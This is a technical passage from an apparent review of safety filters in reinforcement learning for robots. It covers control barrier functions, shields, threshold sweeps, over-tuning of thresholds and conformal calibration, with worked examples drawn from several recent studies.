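A more recent experiment separates the filter from the penalty. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a simulated point robot to cross a square area with obstacles. The robot chooses its velocity directly, and a projection filter with a control barrier function h, the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, corrects it. The team also designed a safety reward:

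100 · [min(∇h·û + αh, 0) + exp(−‖û − u‖²/0.5²) − 1]

Here ∇h·û is the rate at which the proposed velocity would change the distance h. The first term is negative when the proposal breaks the barrier condition, and the exponential part becomes more negative the further the filter has to move the proposal. Suppose the condition allows the robot to approach an obstacle at 0.5 m/s and the policy proposes 1 m/s. The terms are −0.5 and −0.63, so the penalty for that step is about 113 points. Moving towards the goal at full speed adds only 20 points per step, and the penalty for a collision is one point.

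The team tested the variants in 1,000 random environments. Success means reaching the goal:

| Trained with | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The two policies in the upper rows are indistinguishable when the filter is on. When it is off, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than the one trained with no safety mechanism. This fits Könighofer and colleagues' explanation that the unprotected learner had at least hit obstacles and lost reward for it.

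Yang and colleagues conclude that combining a filter and a reward in training lets a policy absorb the safety constraint and run without the filter. In their results, most of the benefit comes from the reward. Adding the filter to training raised unfiltered success from 91.9% to 92.7%, a difference of eight environments in 1,000, which is well within chance. With random noise added to the robot's motion, success was 91.7% with the training filter and 87.6% without it, so the filter may help under disturbances. The four-point gap is hard to judge, however, because the paper doesn't report the number of seeds.

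Even the best policy failed in 7.3% of environments without the filter and 1.0% with it. The policy learned a good deal about safety, but a sevenfold increase in failures is too large to dismiss. Some of these failures may be timeouts rather than collisions. Two cells were also left untested. A filter added only at deployment might have brought the reward-only policy to 99% success too, and filtering during training would then have been unnecessary for the final result.

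### Freezing the filter or replacing it with an exact one

Removal tests the policy. To test the filter, the experimenter can keep it fixed and change what surrounds it. *FAITH* does this on two systems. One is a double integrator that must stay within 1 unit of the centre and can accelerate or brake at no more than 1 unit. Its reward is highest 2 units from the centre, so the policy always gains by breaking the limit. The other is a Safety Gym task in which a car has to drive in a circle within boundaries. The main experiments used three seeds, and the double-integrator tests 4,096 episodes. For starts from which safety was possible, the averages were:

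| Variant | Double integrator: return | Double integrator: safe episodes | Car: return | Car: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −220.6 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
| New policy trained behind the frozen filter | −221.1 | 99.98% | 18.5 | 100% |
| New policy trained behind an exact filter | −219.4 | 100% | – | – |
| Exact optimal controller | −219.4 | 100% | – | – |
| Task policy trained without the filter's corrections | −230.5 | 97.5% | 9.0 | 98.4% |

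The frozen filter worked almost as well with a policy that wasn't used to train it, so it had not merely adapted to the policy it was trained with. This is a demanding test on the double integrator, because the new policy gets more reward outside the limit, so training rewards it for finding any gap in the filter.

Another filter in the same comparison used a simplified model that ignored the limit on acceleration. In one setting, the policy trained with it earned a return of −187 and was never safe. No safe controller can do better than about −219 on this task, so the return alone was enough to show that the policy was unsafe. When experimenters know the best safe return, they should check for results above it.

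Comparing the learned filter with an exact one shows how much performance is lost to the filter and how much to the policy. The exact filter for a double integrator can be worked out by hand, because its safe states follow from its stopping distance, as the car's did. With the exact filter, the learned policy came within 0.03 points of the optimal controller. With the learned filter, the gap was 1.27 points. Nearly all the loss in the full method therefore comes from errors in the learned filter rather than the policy. This comparison isn't possible for the car or a humanoid because nobody has an exact filter for them.

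A further test kept the car's policy and safety function but replaced the network that corrects actions. The substitute tried 1,025 random actions and, from those the safety function accepted, picked the one nearest to the policy's proposal. Every episode on the double integrator was still safe, but the share of safe episodes for the car fell to 96.9%. Both versions use the same safety function, so the difference must come from how they choose a correction. The policy had also learned to work with the original network, so replacing that network may have hurt the policy's performance.

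The last row of the table quantifies the benefit of pre-shielding. When the policy learned without the filter's corrections, the car's return fell by more than half, even though the filter was on in the test. Könighofer and colleagues saw no such effect in Snake, where the agent trained without the shield won 913 games when tested with it, and the agent trained with the shield won 906. The agent trained without the shield had already learned to avoid most collisions, so the shield probably had less to correct. Training with a filter seems to matter more when the reward encourages the policy to approach the limit.

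None of these experiments removes the filter from the finished *FAITH* policy. On the double integrator, that policy has no incentive to stay within the limit without the filter. For a simulated humanoid that had to walk while avoiding protected areas, 99.95% of episodes were safe with the full method and 80.37% with a separate policy trained only to walk. This comparison shows how much the method improves safety, but not how the filtered policy would behave without the filter.

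### The filter needs experience of danger too

A learned filter has a problem similar to the policy's. The better it works, the fewer dangerous situations appear in new training data, and without those examples it can forget how to handle them. *FAITH* therefore keeps a large store of old experience. In some training episodes, it also gives control to a backup policy that looks for the safest action, so that the safety function can learn from the results of such actions.

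Without these backup episodes, the share of safe episodes on the double integrator fell to 83.9%, with a standard deviation of 27.9 points. With three seeds and a maximum of 100%, this is possible only if two runs were almost perfectly safe and the third was safe in about half of its episodes. For the car, the average was 97.7% with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. These figures would fit 0, 1 and 8 failures in 128 test episodes per seed, although the paper doesn't state how many test episodes it used. So in both tasks, most of the unsafe episodes came from a single run, and three runs are too few to tell how often this would happen.

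Eisele and colleagues' method, Dyna-SAuR, generates the dangerous experience artificially. It first learns a model of the robot from recorded data, then trains the filter entirely inside that model, where crashes are harmless. The filter must also avoid regions where the model is uncertain. Many of the simulated runs start 10 to 50 steps before an earlier failure, when the filter may still be able to prevent it.

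The team tested this on a cart-pole that has to reach a goal 4.1 units from the centre, close to the end of the track at 4.8, while keeping the pole within 0.42 radians (24°). Across ten seeds, each run had at most one failure during training, at least a hundred times fewer than the methods it was compared with. This count leaves out the 30,000 steps of initial data that exposed the filter to dangerous situations, which came from a balancing controller with random disturbances and no safety limits. The comparison is still fair, because the learners that couldn't use recorded data got the same number of uncounted steps in the real simulation.

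Three ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method, show what the filter owes to its training. The paper presents them as curves, without a table of final values:

- Starting the simulated runs only from ordinary states increased failures and slightly lowered the return.
- A less compact way of describing which actions to block prevented the filter from becoming reliable and kept returns low.
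- Removing a penalty for blocking too much left a filter that still prevented failures, but the cart-pole earned less.

The penalty is proportional to the share of the force range that the filter blocks. On the cart-pole, the force runs from −1 to 1. The filter outputs a number w between −1 and 1, whose sign determines which end of the range it blocks and whose size determines how much. When w is positive, the filter permits only forces of at least 2w − 1, so an output of 0.1 blocks the 10% of the range below −0.8, while 0.9 blocks 90%. In training, the filter also gains a point for each step without a failure and loses 100 for leaving the safe and certain region. Without the penalty, a filter that blocks 10% of the forces would score the same as one that blocks 90% if both kept the pole up, so the penalty is needed to give the more lenient filter a higher score.

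Eisele and colleagues call the result without the penalty valid but restrictive. Failure counts alone would have given little reason to prefer the complete method, because its advantage showed up in the return. Since a return can fall for other reasons, measuring the share of blocked actions directly in a fixed set of states would have been a clearer test. The ablations also don't show how much the control policy contributes to safety. It learns with a penalty for corrections, so it may well have learned to act safely, but no experiment runs it without the filter.

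### If the filter is always there

A policy's dependence on the filter arguably doesn't matter if the filter runs whenever the robot does, because the policy never has to be safe alone. Oh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the best return through a perfect filter equals the best return of any safe policy, so a policy can rely completely on such a filter without losing return. Könighofer and colleagues similarly recommend, based on their results, keeping the shield on after training.

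The reply is sound for a perfect filter that never switches off. For a real one, it needs evidence about both conditions. Let f be the share of episodes in which the filter is unavailable, and let p_on and p_off be the failure rates with and without it. The overall failure rate is then

(1 − f) · p_on + f · p_off

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained with the filter alone fails in 1.2% of environments with the filter and 61.3% without it. If the filter is unavailable in 2% of episodes, the overall failure rate doubles to 2.4%. For the policy also trained with the safety reward, the same outage raises the rate only from 1.0% to 1.1%. Dependence on the filter can therefore be acceptable when outages are very rare, but judging this requires p_off, the failure rate without the filter, which can't be measured unless the filter is removed during testing.

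A filter can also act too late. The Snake shield took less than a second on average to look 20 steps ahead, but about three seconds in the worst case. Its developers recommend it only where the robot can pause until the computation finishes, which isn't possible in cart-pole because the pole keeps falling. On the real humanoid in *FAITH*, the controller runs 50 times a second but receives only ten laser scans a second, so it may be working with a scan several steps old. The hardware trials were demonstrations and didn't measure how such delays affect safety.

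Yang and colleagues cite noisy sensors as a reason to prefer a policy that needs no filter. Noise does make filtering harder, but a policy that locates obstacles with the same camera receives the same errors. Their simulated results suggest that training with noise may make the policy more tolerant of it, but they did not compare the two options on the real robot.

Reliability has to be measured with the policy the robot will use. A policy trained behind a filter may spend much of its time at the edge of what the filter allows, where a small error in the safety function matters most.

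Most outages would probably be shorter than a whole episode, so switching the filter off for the entire episode is a harsh test. A tester could instead disable it for a random stretch of k steps in otherwise normal episodes and plot the violation rate per episode against k. This is a proposal, not an established method, but it would show how long the policy can stay safe without the filter. On the cart-pole, only small values of k are worth testing because the pole falls quickly.

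## How do the safety function's parameters change the result?

A safety filter has parameters that someone must choose, such as its threshold, the discount factor of its safety function and the size of its penalties. Depending on these values, a filter for the same robot and nominal policy may almost never intervene or may block nearly every action. The values are hard to compare between studies because few have physical units and the same value can mean different things in different tasks.

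### Six kinds of parameter

| Parameter | Unit | What its meaning depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted failure probability | None (0 to 1) | The period it covers, such as one step or a whole episode |
| Threshold on a learned value | Same as the safety function | The scale of the cost and the discount factor |
| Cost budget | Cost per episode | The cost of one violation and the length of an episode |
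| Barrier gain | 1/second, or a share per step | The robot's brakes and top speed, and the control rate |
| Prediction horizon | Seconds or steps | The control rate, if the unit is steps |
| Penalty weight | Reward per unit of what it penalises | The size of the other rewards |

A threshold has a physical meaning if the safety function is a distance. In the car example from the first section, a threshold of 2 meant that the car always needed more than 2 m beyond its stopping distance.

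Discounting weakens the link between the filter's threshold and the probability of failure. With a discount factor γ, the safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues scores a failure that is certain to happen in N steps as γᴺ instead of 1. A filter that allows actions scoring at most 0.05 therefore doesn't limit the chance of failure to 5%. If γ is 0.9, it allows an action that is certain to end in failure, as long as the failure is at least 29 steps away. If γ is 0.99, the failure has to be at least 299 steps away.

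In *FAITH*, a score of zero marks the exact border of the safe states only without discounting. Training uses a discount factor below 1, so even a threshold of zero can misplace the border. The paper therefore describes its safety condition as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate.

The discount factor can also set the scale of the safety function. Eisele and colleagues subtract 100 points for a failure, which equals 1/(1 − γ) when γ is 0.99, and their filter's value stays between −100 and 100. If γ were 0.9, the penalty would be 10 points and the range −10 to 10. A threshold of 50 would therefore be demanding at a γ of 0.99 but impossible to reach at 0.9.

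A permitted failure probability means little unless the period it covers is stated. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a program that computes shields for discrete models. TempestPy defines the risk of an action as the probability of failure if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. One of the paper's code examples counts only failures within 15 steps, while its experiments count failures at any time. An action that makes failure certain at step 20 has a risk of 0 by the first definition and 1 by the second. The meaning of a cost budget also depends on episode length. If each violating step costs 1, a budget of 25 allows violations on 5% of steps in a 500-step episode but only 2.5% in a 1,000-step one.

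Penalty weights affect the result only through their ratios to the other reward terms. Yin and colleagues give their filter a bonus for small changes and a fixed penalty for any violation, whatever its size. If the penalty is 100 times the bonus, one step in violation cancels the bonus for leaving the policy alone for 100 steps. Multiplying every term of the reward by ten would leave the best filter the same, but multiplying only the bonus by ten would make the penalty relatively weaker. Readers therefore can't tell how strict a filter is from a paper that reports the penalty without the other terms.

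### Working through a barrier gain

Suppose a robot approaches a wall and its filter uses the distance d to the wall as the barrier function h. The distance falls at the robot's speed v, so the barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −kh, with gain k, becomes

v ≤ k · d

At 1 m from the wall, a gain of 1 per second permits a speed of 1 m/s, and a gain of 5 per second permits 5 m/s. If the robot can brake at 2 m/s², it needs 0.25 m to stop from the first speed and 6.25 m from the second. With the higher gain, the robot could obey the rule at 1 m, brake as hard as possible from then on, and still hit the wall at about 4.6 m/s.

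The lower gain isn't safe everywhere either. At 10 m it permits 10 m/s, from which the robot needs 25 m to stop. For a gain k and a maximum braking rate b, the stopping distance from the speed permitted at distance d is k²d²/(2b), which is shorter than d only if d is less than 2b/k². This limit is 4 m for a gain of 1 and 16 cm for a gain of 5. A gain that is dangerous on a fast robot can still be safe on a slower one that never reaches the dangerous speeds. A gain of 1 leaves enough room to stop if the robot's top speed is at most 4 m/s, and a gain of 5 if it is at most 0.8 m/s.

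The underlying fault is using distance alone as the barrier function, which ignores speed. The car in the first section used its distance from the wall minus its stopping distance. With that function, any positive gain keeps the car from hitting the wall, provided the model is exact and the filter acts continuously. The gain only determines when braking begins. At 20 m/s, the car starts to brake 80 m from the wall with a gain of 0.5, 60 m with a gain of 1 and 44 m with a gain of 5. It needs 40 m to stop, so a gain of 5 leaves only 4 m for errors in the model or the sensors.

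Digital controllers often use a version of the condition in which the gain is the share of the remaining margin that h may lose in one step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) uses a gain of 0.5 for a simulated four-legged robot whose controller runs 50 times a second. The condition therefore allows the margin to shrink by 97% in five steps, or a tenth of a second. If the controller ran ten times a second, the same loss would take at least half a second.

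### Threshold sweeps from 2017 to 2023

In a sweep, researchers test several values of one parameter and keep everything else the same. The early sweeps of safety thresholds were small, but in most of them, stricter settings reduced both failures and task performance.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared only two thresholds, 0.05 and 0.2, in a simple navigation task with noisy actions. The agent could reach its goal by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer route around them. It took the long route with the threshold at 0.05 and crossed the bridge at 0.2. The paper shows example paths and reports that the behaviour was consistent over several trials. This shows that the threshold can change the agent's route, but the paper doesn't report how often the agent fell into the lava at either setting.

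In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained critics to overestimate the probability of failure and varied the failure probability they permitted per episode. They tested each limit on four simulated robot tasks with four seeds. Stricter limits led to fewer failures in every task and slower learning. Even with a limit of zero, the robots failed quite often early in training, which they attribute mainly to errors in the critic.

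It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the filter. At each step, the filter draws up to 100 actions from the policy and applies the one with the lowest predicted risk among those that pass the threshold. If none pass, it applies the one with the lowest predicted risk overall. If it always draws all 100 actions, the threshold doesn't affect which one it applies. The permitted probability also restricts the policy's updates during training, so the improvement may have come from that restriction instead.

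Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six powered joints. The robot was rewarded for running fast but had to keep its speed at or below 2. The safety function added up discounted future costs, assuming that a backup policy took over and ran the robot backwards. Each step's cost was the speed plus 10, and the 10 was added only to keep the cost from being negative.

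The threshold was 521 plus an adjustable amount, and its meaning depends on the safety function's constant and discount factor. If the discount factor were 0.99, the constant 10 would add 1,000 to the sum, and a total of 521 would correspond to an average speed of about −4.8. Changing either one would change the threshold needed for the same speed limit.

A second parameter, β, controlled how much weight the filter gave to bad outcomes. Instead of the average of the next state's value C, the filter compared this quantity with its threshold:

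(1/β) · log E[exp(βC)]

If the result is below the largest safe value by a margin m, the probability of exceeding that value in the next step is at most exp(−βm). For a margin of 5, the bound is 0.7% if β is 1 and 61% if β is 0.1. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the costs. Multiplying all costs by ten would increase the margin to 50, and β would have to fall from 1 to 0.1 to give the same filter. Over 100 steps, even a bound of 0.7% per step guarantees only about a 51% chance of never exceeding the largest safe value.

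In the sweep, raising the threshold or lowering β increased both the reward and the number of violations. Each combination ran for 100 steps with three seeds, which is enough to see a broad trend but not to measure rare violations. At the most lenient settings, the filtered robot broke the limit about as often as the unfiltered one but earned much less reward. The paper interprets this as evidence that the filter reduced the size of the violations.

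The oldest of these sweeps shows that the trend can be uneven. In *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, Zhou and Li (2017) studied a method that infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations and trains a policy on it. On the cart-pole, they counted a state as unsafe if the pole leaned more than 20° while the cart was more than 0.3 units from the centre on the same side. A program calculated each policy's probability of reaching such a state within 200 steps. If the probability exceeded the limit, the learner received examples of failures to avoid and tried again.

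| Permitted failure probability | Calculated failure probability | Average steps balanced, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 49.1% | 165 |
| 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| 25% | 9.3% | 136 |
| 20% | 17.2% | 122 |
| 15% | 6.9% | 118 |
| 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| 5% | 0.04% | 83 |

Tightening the limit from 25% to 20% nearly doubled the calculated risk. All the policies met their limits, but the search can stop at any risk below the limit. The searches with limits of 30% and 20% probably ended at the same policy, since their results are almost identical and both took ten iterations. The limit of 10% also looks better than 15%, with about the same risk and 18 more steps of balancing. The table gives one result per limit, so some of these differences might disappear if the training were repeated.

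The step counts are averages over 5,000 runs in the simulator, but the risks come from a simplified model that Zhou and Li built from sampled data, so the 0.04% is only as reliable as that model. In their test on MountainCar, the valley task described earlier, the risk was again higher with a stricter limit (47.2% at a limit of 50% and 43.4% at 60%). At a limit of 20%, the car never reached the top in the time allowed.

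### Shields and safety critics in 2026

Pranger and Könighofer tested their shields on a grid with lava and slippery tiles, where the agent had a 10% chance of slipping north or south. They compared shields with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 against an unshielded agent, averaging five training runs for each. With either shield, the agent almost never fell into the lava and earned high rewards early in training. The unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal but fell into the lava throughout training.

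A tenfold change in the threshold made little difference to the outcome. A small grid has a limited number of risk levels, so changing the threshold has no effect unless it crosses one of them. In this task, the threshold effectively sets how far the agent must stay from the lava.

On a second grid, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent, and the shield used a threshold of zero, the strictest possible setting. The shielded agent still learned to reach the goal and avoid capture, while the unshielded agent did badly at both. The shield had an accurate model for planning against the opponent's worst possible moves, and the grid offered a safe route. A learned critic on a robot with continuous motion may have neither advantage.

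Ju and colleagues varied the prediction horizon of their safety critic, which estimates whether a four-legged robot will stay upright over a given number of future steps. They trained it on flat ground and tested it on flat and uneven ground with random pushes. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best compromise. Shorter horizons gave less warning, and a horizon of 50 steps also tended to do worse, particularly when pushes were frequent. Predictions over the longer horizon were harder to learn, and on unfamiliar ground the critic could become so cautious that frequent interventions lowered both returns and success rates.

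### Thirteen settings in one method

The horizon is one of 13 settings that Ju and colleagues list:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Prediction horizon | 5 steps |
| Safety margin, the threshold on the critic's output | 0.5 |
| Discount on training examples with a later failure | 0.95 |
| Share of the most pessimistic predictions used | 0.4 |
| Number of critics | 5 |
| Barrier gain per step | 0.5 |
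| Share of safe examples in each training batch | 0.2 |
| Weight on classifying states correctly | 1 |
| Weight on satisfying the barrier condition | 0.5 |
| Weight on smooth predictions | 0.0001 |
| Weight on keeping the network's weights small | 0.00001 |
| Penalty for relaxing the filter's condition | 1,000 |
| Penalty on the policy for needing corrections | 0.01 |

The paper reports a sweep for only one of the 13 listed settings, the horizon. Trying three values of each setting would take about 1.6 million combinations, before repeating any with different seeds. The paper lists only the settings it describes as most relevant, and leaves out those of PPO, which trains the policy.

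The horizon in the list is 5 steps, although the text recommends 25. The critic predicted falls about 30 steps ahead on flat ground, which would be surprising if it had been trained with a 5-step horizon, so the main results probably used a longer one. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to check the code for the value used.

The safety margin of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because it could apply to the critic's raw output or to the probability that the paper's equations compute from it. The threshold is a 62% predicted chance of staying upright over the horizon if the margin applies to the raw output, but 50% if the code applies it to the probability.

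The settings also interact. When a proposed action breaks the filter's condition, the filter computes a correction and then shrinks it to this share of its full size:

‖a‖² / (‖a‖² + σ²/λ)

Here, a measures how strongly the predicted safety responds to the action, σ is the disagreement between the five critics, and λ is the penalty for relaxing the condition. If ‖a‖² is 0.01 and σ is 1, the filter applies 91% of the correction when λ is 1,000 but only 9% when λ is 10. At the lower value, even a strict safety margin would have little effect, so a sweep of the margin alone would give very different results at these two values of λ.

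### Why a stricter setting can be less safe

A stricter threshold can't let through more of the dangerous actions in a fixed set of proposals. But when the robot is running, each rejection changes where it goes next, and it may end up in a worse situation.

One reason is a weak fallback. Suppose each handover to the fallback has a 1% chance of failure. With a loose threshold, the filter hands over once every five episodes and misses a fatal action in 0.5% of episodes, so about 0.7% of episodes fail. With a strict threshold, it misses a fatal action in 0.1% of episodes but hands over three times per episode, so about 3% of episodes fail. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) takes a fixed number of steps to search for a nearby action that its safety critic accepts, and hands over to a learned fallback policy if it finds none. A stricter threshold leaves fewer acceptable actions,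 so such a filter would probably use its fallback more often.

The safety function can also be wrong in states it hasn't learned about. One version of Ju and colleagues' filter used the simulator's standard model to predict the robot's next state. On uneven ground with strong pushes, the predicted safety score at one point fell to about 0.5, while the score of the state that actually followed stayed close to 1, so the filter changed the robot's actions unnecessarily. A stricter margin would make the filter intervene more often because of errors like this, and a needless correction can itself unbalance a walking robot.

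A strict threshold during training can also leave the critic with too few examples of dangerous behaviour. Srinivasan and colleagues choose pre-training actions that score just below the threshold, so that the critic learns what happens near the border between safe and unsafe behaviour. If the threshold is too strict, these actions may be far from the real border, and the critic gets little evidence about where it is.

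Changing the threshold of a trained filter is a different experiment from retraining the filter with a new threshold. Srinivasan and colleagues' critic estimates the risk for a policy that obeys the threshold used in training. If a tester changes only the threshold, the policy behaves differently and the estimates may no longer apply. The two experiments can produce different results, so researchers should report which one they ran.

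Finally, a strict threshold may leave no permitted action. Bharadhwaj and colleagues recalculate theirs after each round of training as

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V)

where χ is the permitted failure probability and V is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round. With γ at 0.99 and χ at 0.03, one failure in 100 episodes gives a threshold of 0.0002, and five failures give −0.0002. A probability can't be negative, so if the critic's scores behave like probabilities, no action passes. When χ is zero, this happens after any round with a failure. The filter then simply picks the action with the lowest score, which helps only if the critic ranks the actions correctly.

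Lederer and colleagues describe a similar limit for β. Beyond a critical value, no action satisfies the safety condition, an effect known in control theory as "neurotic breakdown". Pranger and Könighofer's shields allow only the least risky actions in such cases, and *FAITH* similarly prioritizes reducing harm. These are sensible emergency rules, but they make the threshold irrelevant on the steps where they apply. If they apply on most steps, tightening the threshold further will hardly help. Counting the steps on which no action passed would show whether a sweep has reached this point.

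## When is a threshold over-tuned, and can it be set from data?

Choosing a filter's threshold from test results is sensible, but the same results are then poor evidence that the filter is safe. Suppose an engineer tries 20 thresholds, finds one with no failures in 100 episodes, and reports those 100 episodes as the filter's safety record. The threshold may be over-tuned, meaning that it suits these particular episodes and its score overstates how safe it will be in others. If the engineer instead runs the chosen threshold in new episodes and reports only those, trying the 20 thresholds was ordinary calibration.

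### Picking the best of 20 thresholds

Suppose all 20 thresholds truly fail in 2% of episodes, so none is better than any other, and each gets 100 independent episodes. The probability that a given threshold has no failures is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.133

and the probability that at least one of the 20 has none is

1 − (1 − 0.133)²⁰ ≈ 0.94

The sweep will therefore almost always produce a threshold with no failures in its test, even though every threshold would sometimes fail. The 20 tests together would contain about 40 failures, but a reader who sees only the best threshold's score cannot know this.

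The 95% upper bound of 3% on the failure rate after 100 clean episodes also no longer holds. If 20 thresholds all fail in 3% of episodes, the chance that at least one has a clean record is 62%, compared with about 5% for a single threshold. A tester can correct for this by dividing the 5% by 20 and solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.0025, which raises the bound from 3.0% to 5.8%.

Testing the winning threshold on fresh episodes usually takes fewer episodes than correcting the bound. To bring the corrected bound back to 3%, the winner would need 197 episodes without a failure, so the sweep would have to run 197 for every threshold, or 3,940 in total. The original sweep plus 100 fresh episodes for the winner takes only 2,100. Fresh episodes remove the bias because the threshold is chosen before they begin. In the example, the winner has a 2% chance of failing in each fresh episode, like any other threshold,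 so it has only a 13% chance of completing all 100 without a failure.

The selection bias is small when one threshold is much better than the rest. If one fails in 0.1% of episodes and the other 19 fail in 20%, a threshold with no failures in testing is almost certainly the good one. The bias is largest when the candidates are nearly equal and each is tested on few episodes.

The same effect occurs throughout machine learning. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of agents that play video games, notes that picking the best of several candidates biases the winner's score upwards. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed benchmark data on tuning and found that overtuning was usually mild but occasionally severe. In about 10% of cases, the selected settings did worse on new data than the default or the first settings tried. That figure doesn't come from safety filters, so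 it could be quite different for thresholds.

### Shared seeds and new training runs

Running every threshold with the same seeds makes comparisons more precise, but also makes the thresholds likely to fail in the same episodes. If all 20 behaved identically, the sweep would be a single test, and the chance of finding a clean record would be 13% instead of 94%. If they formed five independent groups of four identical thresholds, the chance would be 51%. A real sweep is likely to fall between the extremes, because neighbouring thresholds make many of the same decisions.

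A threshold is then less likely to win by luck, but the tuning episodes are still unsuitable for the final score. An easy set of 100 starting states makes every threshold look good. If the simulator and policy are deterministic once the seed is set, repeating the winning threshold's test with the same seeds will reproduce its clean record exactly. The final score therefore needs fresh episodes with new seeds.

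A threshold can also be tuned to one particular trained filter. Retraining with a different seed produces a different safety function, which the old threshold may not suit. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) measured a similar effect for general training settings, selecting them on one, three or five seeds and then testing them on five others. On Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, the best settings found by one tuning program performed more than four times worse on the test seeds. Adding tuning seeds helped only up to a point. The paper recommends tuning on several seeds and testing on separate ones, and notes that it is almost impossible to tell which seeds published studies used for tuning and which for testing.

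Even a fresh test doesn't measure variation in the tuning itself. It evaluates only the threshold chosen in this sweep, and another team following the same procedure might choose a different one. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) criticizes the usual practice of tuning first and reporting afterwards for this reason, and describes an alternative in which researchers repeat the whole tuning process several times. Repeating it matters when the claim is that a method is easy to make safe, but a team that only wants to deploy one finished filter can skip it.

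### A fair test can still fail to transfer

Suppose a threshold fails in 0% of its tuning episodes, 2% of fresh episodes with the same simulator settings, and 15% of episodes with stronger disturbances. Selecting a threshold by its tuning results produces gaps like the rise from 0% to 2%. The further rise to 15% is a failure to transfer to the new conditions, and it would have occurred even if the engineer had picked the threshold without looking at any results. Running more episodes under the original settings would give a better estimate of the 2% rate but would not reveal the higher failure rate under stronger disturbances.

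A threshold that still works after one kind of change, such as a new task, a new nominal policy, a different disturbance level or a move to a real robot, may fail after another. When GS and colleagues added noise, failures rose. They ran 10,000 episodes per setting, too many for chance to explain the rise, so the threshold failed to transfer.

The Q-learning filter of Sue and colleagues shows why the two problems need separate evidence. Its threshold is 0 in theory, but the team chose 67.38 for the Dubins car from a parameter sweep and used 90 on the soft robotic limb hardware. A high threshold is not in itself a sign of over-tuning, because the proof for 0 assumes an exact safety function. A higher threshold makes this filter stricter, so a positive value leaves room for errors in a learned safety function.

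The Dubins car's perfect safety record is partly a product of selection if the sweep used the ten runs that supplied the headline result, but not if it used other episodes. A threshold of 67.38 could have come from either, so calling it over-tuned would be unjustified without evidence about the sweep. Running the same filter at 67.38 with new seeds would show whether the record holds up. The team's test with swapped policies offers some reassurance that the filter's safety doesn't depend on one nominal policy, but it used the same simulated car.

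The limb had its own filter and safety function, so its threshold of 90 is not on the same scale as 67.38 and doesn't show that 67.38 failed to transfer either. Testing transfer directly would mean choosing a threshold for the limb in simulation, leaving it unchanged, and counting violations on the hardware.

### Calibrating on held-out examples

Conformal calibration replaces the sweep with a rule. The engineer chooses an acceptable error rate, and the threshold follows from the scores of held-out examples, which played no part in training. Mootz and colleagues used it for the rolling-ball filters described in the first section, where a high score means danger. They divided 3,000 episodes of random actions into 1,600 for training, 400 for choosing settings, 600 for calibration and 400 for the final test, and generated the last 1,000 only after fixing all the models and settings. To let through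 at most 2% of dangerous actions, they proceeded as follows:

1. Take one dangerous action from each calibration episode that contains any, which gives 598 examples.
2. Score them with the finished classifier and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply 0.02 by 599 (the examples plus one future action) and round down to 11.
4. Use the 11th-lowest score as the threshold, and block every action that scores at least that much.

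A new dangerous action is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 11/599, or 1.8%. This limit holds for any classifier, though a bad one has to block more harmless actions to meet it.

The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new one could swap places without changing the probabilities. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable, but successive steps of one episode generally aren't, so the team took only one action from each episode. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) handles this problem by reducing each held-out trajectory to one number, a quantile of the uncertainty at its steps. It uses the threshold to recognise situations unlike the training data.

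In the test, the three filters let through 1.8%, 2.1% and 2.1% of dangerous actions, which is consistent with the 2% target. But the guarantee holds only on average, over all dangerous actions and over possible calibration sets. The filter that couldn't detect the block let through 15.3% of the actions that were dangerous because of it. With 598 examples, the true rate would exceed 2% for about a third of calibration sets and 2.8% for about one in twenty.

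It also does not limit the share of episodes that end in a collision, because one episode can contain many dangerous proposals. When a planner controlled the ball, about 7% of episodes ended in contact with a wall or the block under the best of the three learned filters, compared with 48% without a filter. However, the calibration covered random actions, not a planner's proposals, which Mootz and colleagues leave for future work.

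The engineer still has to choose the permitted error rate and collect enough examples. A limit of 2% requires at least 49 dangerous calibration examples, and a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999. Someone also has to decide what counts as dangerous. *AnySafe* (2025) presents a filter that lets users specify new things to avoid while it is running, and the size of its unsafe region varied with the calibration set. When running, the filter also added a manually chosen margin of 0.1 to the calibrated radius.

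### When the new threshold changes the data

Changing the threshold changes where the robot goes, so calibration data collected with the old threshold may no longer be representative. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) addresses this in two phases.

Their simulated car has to overtake a slower vehicle while avoiding one coming the other way. The nominal policy drives forward without avoiding either vehicle. A learned safety function V estimates how well a learned fallback policy can keep the car out of danger, with higher values meaning safer. In the first phase, the team takes one state from each of 10,000 trajectories, runs the fallback from there, and records how much V overestimated the result. The threshold is the 94th percentile of these errors, with a small correction for sample size. The filter then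 switches to the fallback whenever V for the predicted next state is at or below this threshold, rather than at or below 0.

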